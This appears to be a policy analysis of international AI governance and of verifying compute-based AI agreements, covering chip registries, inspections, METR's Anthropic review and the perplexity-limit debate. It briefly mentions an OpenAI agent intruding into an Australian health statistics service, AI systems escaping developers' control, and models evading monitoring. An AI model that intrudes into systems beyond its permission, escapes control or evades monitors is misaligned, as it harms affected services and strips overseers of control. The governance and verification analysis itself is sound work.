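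As predicted, states have proposed or started rival bodies, but exclusion from existing ones only partly explains why. China was outside the network of safety institutes when it proposed its own organisation, but it had a seat at the summits and at the UN. The United States started a supply-chain group although it could join almost any existing body. Russia had helped to write the Budapest Convention before it asked the UN for a different treaty. States seem to found rival bodies when they expect to have more influence in them, whether or not they have been excluded from existing ones.

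**Narrow technical rules.** Incident reporting appears in the Finnish-Norwegian call, the Paris Declaration, the US-China agreement and all four speeches to the Council. But governments have not agreed on what counts as an incident, so only the proposal has spread so far.

AI rules may also not spread as radio rules did. A state has reason to follow the frequency table because ignoring it ruins the state's own reception, but a company that skips a safety test may be able to release its model sooner. Companies also have little incentive to report incidents, since doing so embarrasses them and benefits others. Australia's prime minister did not disclose the June intrusion by an OpenAI agent into a health statistics service until the day of the Council meeting in September. Standard tests will probably spread fastest if large customers or national regulators insist on them.

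**The risk of voting.** The only contested vote so far was in February, on the UN panel's members. The United States lost, but this did the panel little harm because governments have no seats on it to give up. Singapore's convention would be a much better test of the risk. A simple majority in the General Assembly could start negotiations without the support of China or the United States, just as a simple majority started those on the cybercrime treaty. Western states stayed in the cybercrime talks partly because the two-thirds rule let them block the clauses they most disliked. China and the United States would have less reason to stay in talks on AI, because they could not count on enough allies to block a limit on their own laboratories.

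### Is the internet the right comparison?

The internet disputes are a good guide to how governments will behave in UN meetings on AI. Many of the same states are arguing in the same forums and making the same complaints about sovereignty and dependence on American companies. Developing countries are again asking for more access and training than richer states offer.

The comparison is weaker for safety. Every government in Tunis wanted the internet to keep working, and it would have done so without an agreement. An advanced AI system that escaped its developers' control, or helped someone make a biological weapon, could harm states on both sides of the dispute. Countries also have a reason to adopt common network standards, because their users want to reach each other, but a country can use a powerful AI model regardless of which tests its neighbour's model has passed.

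Balakrishnan and many others compare AI to nuclear weapons, since both technologies could cause a catastrophe and only a few states lead in them. But uranium enrichment needs specialised plants that make a product with few uses, and governments control nearly all of it. Private companies build most advanced AI and sell it for ordinary office work. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone with enough computing power can copy and run it, whereas a bomb design is useless without fissile material.

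The IAEA's history is also less encouraging than its reputation suggests. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. The IAEA, founded eleven years later, has never had the power to disarm the states with the largest arsenals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required most states to accept inspections while five kept their weapons and made only a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. The leading nuclear powers accepted an agency that mainly restrained other states. The United States and China might accept an AI agency on those terms, but it would not limit the laboratories where the greatest risks arise. It would also conflict with Balakrishnan's wish to give every state a meaningful stake.

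The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is a more hopeful precedent. It could take effect only after at least eleven states with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, and it restricted members' trade with non-members. Richer members later paid poorer ones to comply. The United States, a leading producer, supported the treaty. However, scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer, and companies could make substitutes for the chemicals. Nobody can yet measure the risk from advanced AI nearly as well, and AI has no substitute that governments would consider equally good.

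### Adding a shared loss to the bargaining game

The bargaining game used above to explain the splits can include this danger. In the version that ended in a split, an incumbent and a challenger each got 3 if talks failed. Each side's favourite rule gave it 4 and the other side 2, so neither would accept the other's rule.

Now suppose that unmanaged AI would reduce each side's payoff by L, and that either rule would prevent this loss. If talks fail, each side gets 3 − L. Accepting the other side's rule is worth 2, which is more than 3 − L when L is greater than 1. Both sides would then prefer either rule to none.

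They still have to choose a rule. As before, the game has an equilibrium in which each side usually insists on its favourite. For L above 1, each side does so with probability (L + 1) / (2L), and the two sides agree with probability (L² − 1) / (2L²).

| Loss to each side (L) | Each gets if talks fail | Chance that each insists on its own rule | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | Neither accepts the other's rule | None without side payments |
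| 1.2 | 1.8 | 92% | 15% |
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 38% |
| 4 | −1 | 63% | 47% |

In this equilibrium the chance of agreement never reaches one half, however large the loss. Real negotiators can talk to each other, try again and divide a rule into parts, so the figures are too pessimistic as forecasts. But they do show that two sides can recognise a common danger and still fail to agree on whose rule to follow.

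The result also changes if the two sides disagree about the danger. Suppose the United States expects to lose 0.5 from it and China expects to lose 1.5. If talks fail, the United States expects to get 2.5 and China 1.5. China would then accept the American rule, which gives it 2, but the United States would refuse the Chinese rule. The less worried government gets the rule it prefers, so each government has a reason to understate its worry.

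Side payments can produce an agreement at any loss above zero. At a loss of 0.5, the incumbent could pay the challenger between 0.5 and 1.5 to accept the incumbent's rule, and both would do better than if talks failed. The obvious American payment to China would be advanced chips, but chips are also a large part of the advantage the United States is trying to protect.

All this assumes that an agreement would prevent the entire loss. If it prevented only half, L would have to exceed 2 before both sides accepted either rule without a payment. Leaders who doubt that the other side would keep its promises will therefore sign only if the danger is much larger.

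### Whether leaders expect the loss

Company leaders say they take the danger seriously. Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could threaten "humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He has also called for developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have backed the idea but given few details. Oweke complained that the companies urge governments to unite on safety but have "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" at UN discussions of AI. Their warnings may still be sincere, because any company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals.

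Governments' interest in AI has grown quickly. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, while four years earlier five did. UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed runaway AI among three existential threats. But many of the speeches concerned access and fairness, so the count is weak evidence of how many leaders fear a catastrophe.

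The two governments that matter most have acted as though AI were dangerous but falling behind were more dangerous. After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. A new American rule on chip exports took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. If the American government thinks its lead already protects it from most of the loss, L is small in its own calculation, even if it considers AI very dangerous when others control it.

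The two powers have found some agreement where it required little of either. They agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press, and later endorsed human involvement in major military decisions. Both governments would lose heavily from an accidental war, and they can make one less likely without giving up a model or a chip. These agreements are consistent with the game, but also with the simpler explanation that leaders wanted something to announce after a summit.

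Trust is a further difficulty. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, who expects Beijing to fulfil its promises gradually to retain leverage if Washington becomes tougher. A treaty could allow for this by matching each side's steps with steps by the other. That works better for tariffs than for limits on training dangerous models, because a state might need to train such a model only once.

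### Chips and downloadable models

Very few companies can train the most capable models, and they depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs many of the chips they use, a Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones, and a Dutch company supplies the machines that print the finest circuits. As the digital rights lawyer Nighat Dad told Stokel-Walker, "The brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them. An agreement among a few governments could therefore cover most of the development of these models, much as the tariff agreement needed only the main traders in computers to join.

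Concentration also gives the United States a good alternative to a treaty. Washington can limit what China buys without asking the UN or accepting limits on American laboratories. Bessent thought Chinese chip makers were "probably many years behind". If he is right, export controls will remain useful for some time, and the United States has less reason to make concessions for Chinese cooperation.

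The gap in models is much shorter. By late 2026 the best downloadable Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. If the United States halted its own companies' AI development for a year and China did not do the same, the American lead might disappear. A treaty without China would therefore be hard to defend in Washington, and one without the United States would not cover the strongest models.

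Downloadable models also limit what any agency could do. Once people have copies, an agency cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. The signatories in Paris acknowledged this danger and also wanted to preserve the benefits of open models, but they did not say how to reconcile the two. An agreement on frontier laboratories could still delay the most dangerous abilities, but it would have to apply before models are released, and the delay would last only as long as everyone near the frontier took part.

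### One agency or several

In 2020, Cihon, Maas and Kemp weighed the case for a central AI body. One body could have more political influence, avoid duplicated work and make participation cheaper for poor countries. But states would build it slowly and find it hard to change, which is a serious fault when the technology may be very different by the time the treaty is in force.

The later record supports their warning about a badly designed central body more than it supports the case for a single agency. Governments have kept several loosely connected bodies going while rejecting any that would have authority over the leading companies. With several bodies, work on incidents can also continue when talks on limits fail. This arrangement mainly disadvantages poorer states with few experts to send.

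In Stokel-Walker's article, Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, sensibly proposes that national or regional authorities make the rules where they can. The UN would concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. Many states could join such a system without agreeing on who should govern AI.

The trade agreements offer a better design for limits on frontier models than a General Assembly treaty does. Each government could write its own commitments into a schedule, as governments did for telephone services, and receive benefits that outsiders do not, such as reliable access to chips or test results. The agreement would take effect only when its members held a set share of the world's advanced computing power, so that no member would have to slow down while a large competitor stayed out.

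If the threshold were 90%, as it was for computer tariffs, the United States would certainly have a veto, and so would China if it held more than a tenth of the total. The design's main weakness is that, although it would prevent a repeat of Dubai, it could delay the treaty indefinitely if either country did not sign. A threshold low enough to let one of them stay out would bring the treaty into force sooner, but its members would be bound by limits that their strongest competitor could ignore.

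## Verifying an AI agreement: what the earlier cases can and cannot predict

None of the failed efforts on news, domain names, telecommunications or cyber security included inspection, so they can't show whether inspectors could tell what a data centre was computing. They do show how governments react when somebody asks for authority over their companies or access to what is inside their borders.

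The agreements that held needed little checking, because the victims of a breach usually noticed it themselves. A country can measure interference with its own radio signals, and an exporter who pays a forbidden tariff has the customs bill as evidence. If a company secretly trained a model beyond an agreed limit, other states might see no sign of it, so someone would have to check for breaches.

### Six ways to check

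*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement. The proposals rely mainly on controlling the specialised chips that train AI models, because inspectors can count chips more easily than models, which anyone can copy.

States would begin by declaring their large data centres, the chips in them and their biggest training runs. Some laws already regulate large runs. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites the EU's AI Act, which applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a California law with a threshold of 10^26. A declaration gives inspectors a starting point and makes a later lie easier to prove, but by itself it doesn't reveal what the state leaves out. It also requires the state to disclose where its computing power is and who owns it, and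 the owners may include its armed forces.

A chip registry would follow each AI chip from the factory to the building where its owner installs it. This is feasible because the supply chain is narrow. Only three companies, for example, make the fast memory the chips need. A registry would show if a country had bought more chips than it had declared, but it would miss many of the chips sold before it began. The world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million are unaccounted for. Governments would also have to let foreigners see how much computing power each domestic company was buying.

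Satellites can find large data centres without the host's permission, mainly from their cooling equipment. In one test, software that sorted satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but smaller centres have cooling equipment much like that of hospitals and hotels. Electricity records can help if the utility hands them over, although factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw heavy, constant power. Foreigners would also learn about a country's other industries from those records.

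Neither satellites nor electricity bills show what the chips are computing. Meters inside a declared data centre might, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that power readings alone are weak evidence. In the worst case, readings from one type of Nvidia chip could not rule out hidden work as large as the machine's whole declared capacity. Better evidence requires giving the verifier more access. When the verifier could also repeat the declared work under observed conditions, and other restrictions applied, the hidden work that might go unnoticed fell to about 6% of that capacity.

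Seven of the eight proposals would send inspectors into data centres. Inspectors could count the chips, install cameras and meters, and repeat part of a declared training run to see whether they got the same result. But they can't visit a site they don't know about, and inspection demands more of the host than the other methods do. An inspector might learn how a company trains its models or get close enough to steal one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from military sites, so that inspectors come across fewer unrelated secrets.

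The two sides may not trust each other's measuring devices either. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The record would help inspectors check declared work, but the method isn't designed to find undeclared chips.

Engineers could also build chips that report their location, keep a signed record of their work or stop running without a valid licence. In principle, these checks reveal the least of any method, because an inspector could confirm that a training run stayed under a limit without seeing the model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), current secure hardware suits small tasks on a single chip better than a whole frontier training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation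 of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty in which location tracking through chip software has only a supplementary role.

Distrust of the manufacturer may be a bigger obstacle than the engineering. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. A treaty that relied on American chips to report on their Chinese owners would require China to accept almost exactly what it had complained about.

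The sixth method is to protect employees who report violations and to let inspectors interview them. Scher and Thiergart think it would be critical if states needed verification soon, since it requires no new technology. A large data centre involves researchers, technicians, cooling engineers and hardware suppliers, and any of them might notice a false declaration or know of a hidden site. But inspectors can't count on someone coming forward when they need information. The state also loses control over what its citizens tell foreigners, and many governments treat such disclosures as espionage. This method would probably uncover more in California than in a country without independent courts or newspapers.

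### How many chips a large training run needs

The size of a training run determines which of these methods can find it. Take a run of 10^27 operations on chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed.

1. Each chip does 0.4 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.
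2. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so each chip does about 3.46 × 10^21 operations in that time.
3. The run therefore needs 10^27 ÷ (3.46 × 10^21), or about 290,000 chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the power demand of 10,000 such chips at about 10 megawatts, so this run would draw about 290 megawatts, 29 times the level at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre. The site would also need a large electricity connection, extensive cooling equipment and about 1.4% of the world's advanced AI chips. A government would find it very hard to hide such a site, though it might be able to hide what the site was for.

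A lower limit is much harder to check. The table shows the same calculation for thresholds in existing laws and in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

| Operations | Where the threshold appears | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | Ban in two of the proposals | 290,000 | 290 MW |
| 10^26 | California's law | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 10^25 | The EU's AI Act; ban in one proposal | 2,900 | 2.9 MW |
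| 10^24 | Ban in the treaty by Scher and colleagues | 290 | 0.29 MW |

Satellites could be relied on only for the first two rows. The strictest treaty would therefore depend most on registries, inspectors and informants.

As algorithms improve, dangerous training needs fewer chips and moves to lower rows of the table. Rahman cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach the same result falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 290,000 chips to train today would take about 32,000 in two years and 3,600 in four. After about three years, it would take too few chips for satellites to detect reliably.

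How much this matters depends on the treaty's purpose. If states want to slow the development of the most advanced models, they need to monitor only the largest projects, which will probably stay large because developers use efficiency gains to build stronger models. If states want to prevent anyone from gaining a particular ability, such as AI help with designing a pathogen, they have to search for smaller and smaller projects each year.

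Spreading training over many sites weakens any check based on the size of a building, though Rahman concludes that chip registries, whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make such training possible to monitor again. Verification then depends more on the methods that need a government's cooperation.

### Where states accepted inspectors and where they refused

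Arms-control treaties provide better evidence about inspection than the internet disputes do, although the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has limits. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines several of these treaties, including some under which the leading powers admitted foreign inspectors.

Inspectors from the IAEA, the nuclear agency, report to a board of 35 governments. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22. The board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone itself. In Iran's case, inspectors depended on informants to tell them where to look. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret programme in 2002, and the agency then inspected and found Iran in breach of its obligations.

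The United States and Russia inspected each other directly, without an intermediary agency. Under their first strategic arms treaty, START I, inspectors could arrive at short notice. They also monitored some plants around the clock and checked any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. New START, which took effect in 2011, relied on periodic visits and data exchanges.

Russia halted the New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but they had lost an important way to check each other's compliance. The treaty expired in February 2026. The inspections stopped because of a war rather than a discovery about missiles.

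The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best precedent for inspecting private companies. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, and any member can demand a surprise inspection of another. The host may cover sensitive equipment and put away papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, provided it finds another way to satisfy the inspectors. American chemical companies supported the convention and helped work out such rules. Even so, the US Senate insisted that no sample taken in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory. The convention also did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons and failing to comply with inspections, and the other members suspended some of its rights.

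The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it but kept a weapons programme secret until defectors revealed it. From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that visits would not catch a determined violator and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. Wasil and colleagues also cite the concern about proprietary information.

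Within a few years, the same country accepted inspectors in its chemical plants and refused them in its biological laboratories. One difference was that drug companies were much warier of inspection than chemical companies had been. Another was that inspectors would have found it harder to recognize a weapons program in a laboratory, which may use the same equipment for a vaccine as for a weapon. They might also have learned trade secrets, since a single sample can contain a valuable product.

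AI has the same verification problem as biology, but in a more severe form. The same chips can do permitted and forbidden work, and the details that would convince an inspector are often the ones a competitor most wants. But the largest AI data centres are easier to find than a small laboratory, which makes counting chips more acceptable than examining models. If the precedent of 2001 is a guide, governments will agree to chip counts long before they agree to model inspections.

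### Who inspects, who sees the results and whose companies are exposed

The earlier disputes help most with the question of who inspects. Article 32 of the Budapest Convention, which covers stored data, came closest to foreign access, and Russia cited it as the reason for not signing. An AI inspector would need far more access than that article gives the police, and might need it without the company's consent.

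Private evaluators would meet the same resistance that outside organisations have met in the UN's talks on cyber security and cybercrime. There is no obvious choice of inspector, because Russia would object to a non-profit, the United States to a UN agency, and many developing countries to a team drawn only from the leading powers.

States will also disagree about who sees the results. American and Russian officials discussed problems under START I in a confidential commission, which suited both governments because each had secrets to protect. A body with 193 members would have trouble keeping a report confidential. If it showed the full findings only to the states with the largest laboratories, the other states would have to trust their account. Brazil and others attacked a very similar arrangement in Tunis.

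The burden on companies would be very uneven. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute about 1.1 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 5.5%, to China, and American companies own most of the others. If inspectors went where the chips were, they would spend most of their time with American firms. China's 5.5% would also be less than the 10% it would need to block an agreement with the 90% threshold used for computer tariffs, although the figure may omit chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

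Inspection would require the United States to reveal more than China, but a limit that took effect now could keep China permanently in second place. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports a similar explanation of why the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan: it expected the plan to lock in American dominance.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

In 2026 the American company Anthropic tried a voluntary version of inspection. It invited METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced models, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the results, says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing,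 staffing and test scores. It takes no payment for such work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Readers cannot check this estimate because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

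That reason may well be genuine, and it makes verification difficult. An inspector who wants to know how fast a laboratory is advancing has to look at the methods behind its progress, which are its most valuable secrets. A METR pilot earlier in the year, which examined the risk of AI agents going out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supports this reading. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The companies seem to have found it easier to let METR publish evidence about safety failures than Anthropic did to let it publish evidence about progress.

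The exercise also shows that a company's own declaration may be worth little. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version of that report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called exceeding a factor of two "plausible", and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models concerned was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. This can happen without anyone lying, because a company close to a limit can choose the reading that keeps it below.

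METR's independence had limits that a treaty would need to remove. Anthropic decided whether to invite METR and what METR could publish. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work, which is the sort of thing a treaty inspector would want to know. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions, and disclosed that one of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

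Still, the evaluators saw the evidence and were free to say that the company had withheld it from the public. An international scheme could work similarly, with inspectors who see nearly everything and publish only a verdict. An American reader may trust METR's verdict on Anthropic. The Chinese government would have much less reason to trust it, and the US government would have as little reason to trust a Chinese evaluator's verdict on a Chinese laboratory.

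*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside evaluators to work inside the leading laboratories and has named METR as a suitable one. It also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI supports the idea. In this respect AI companies have been more open than the drug companies were in 2001, but they have offered access to evaluators they know, on terms they helped to set.

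### The disagreement over perplexity

METR was also confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. Inspectors who counted only chips could therefore have missed it, which is a good reason to measure the models as well. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to do so.

AI companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures and suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not pass a limit until they had become better at understanding and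 monitoring their models.

Unlike a count of chips, perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms. It is also a single number, so a company can disclose it without explaining how it achieved the result. Pachocki conceded that disclosing even this number gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that the measure has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises them.

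Kaplan's first objection is that perplexity doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks developers could make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model less capable. And a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

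The first objection has some independent support. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among models with downloadable weights, ability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as ability at the frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by half at most. That is doubtful, because companies facing a cap would put more effort into other ways of improving their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also points out that scores are hard to compare between companies, because they depend on the data and on how a model divides text into pieces, both of which vary.

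These are reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, which nobody in the exchange proposed. Pachocki wanted other measurements alongside it. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought a simple limit on perplexity would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

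The disagreement matters for a treaty because the choice of measure decides who has to stop first. A company that is strong in pretraining reaches a limit on perplexity early, while one that is strong in reinforcement learning reaches a limit on overall ability early. The earlier disputes involved the same bargaining problem. Two companies in the same city have not settled it, even though their experts share most of their assumptions. The American and Chinese governments would each also have to consider whether the other had chosen its measure to win the race.

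### Two states or all of them

Governments could start with a scheme between the United States and China or try to include everyone.

| | Two-state scheme | Universal scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Officials of the other government | International staff |
| Who sees the results | Both governments | A governing board, and perhaps every member |
| Closest precedent | New START | The IAEA; the Chemical Weapons Convention |
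| Main gap | Laboratories and data centres elsewhere | Any leading power that refuses to join |
| Likeliest way to fail | An unrelated quarrel ends the visits | The leading powers reject the inspectors |

Judging by the earlier cases, the two-state scheme is the better place to start. Each side would gain access in exchange for what it gave, and neither could be outvoted. The two governments could keep the results to themselves and discuss suspicions in a small commission, perhaps one developed from the channel for AI incidents they agreed to open in September. They could begin with the largest data centres, which both can already see from space.

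Such an arrangement would be fragile, though. New START set clear limits on objects that inspectors could count and built on decades of earlier treaties, but its inspections still ended over Ukraine. American and Chinese officials have no comparable habit of visiting each other's sensitive sites. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the two countries would check each other's enforcement or say what should happen after someone finds a violation, and these may be the hardest parts.

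Two states could not run a chip registry alone either. They would need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where the main suppliers are, and of any country where American or Chinese companies rent large data centres. Including Taiwan would be especially awkward. It makes most of the chips, but a UN agency could not simply admit it, because it is not a UN member and China regards it as a province. There are ways around this. Taiwan joined the tariff agreement on computers as a separate customs territory, and IAEA inspectors visit its nuclear plants although it is not a member of the agency.

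A universal scheme would cover more places and answer the complaint that a few powerful states decide for everyone. But the United States would probably refuse it, and China might too. If it mainly restrained other states, as nuclear inspection does, inspectors could still watch for new entrants, which would be useful as training becomes cheaper.

Governments could combine the two, with reciprocal inspections between the United States and China and a wider registry that supplier countries help to run. As in the agreements that held, each participant would contribute something the others needed. Other countries would still have to decide whether to trust findings they could not see, and they would have more reason to trust them if some inspectors came from states without a frontier laboratory.
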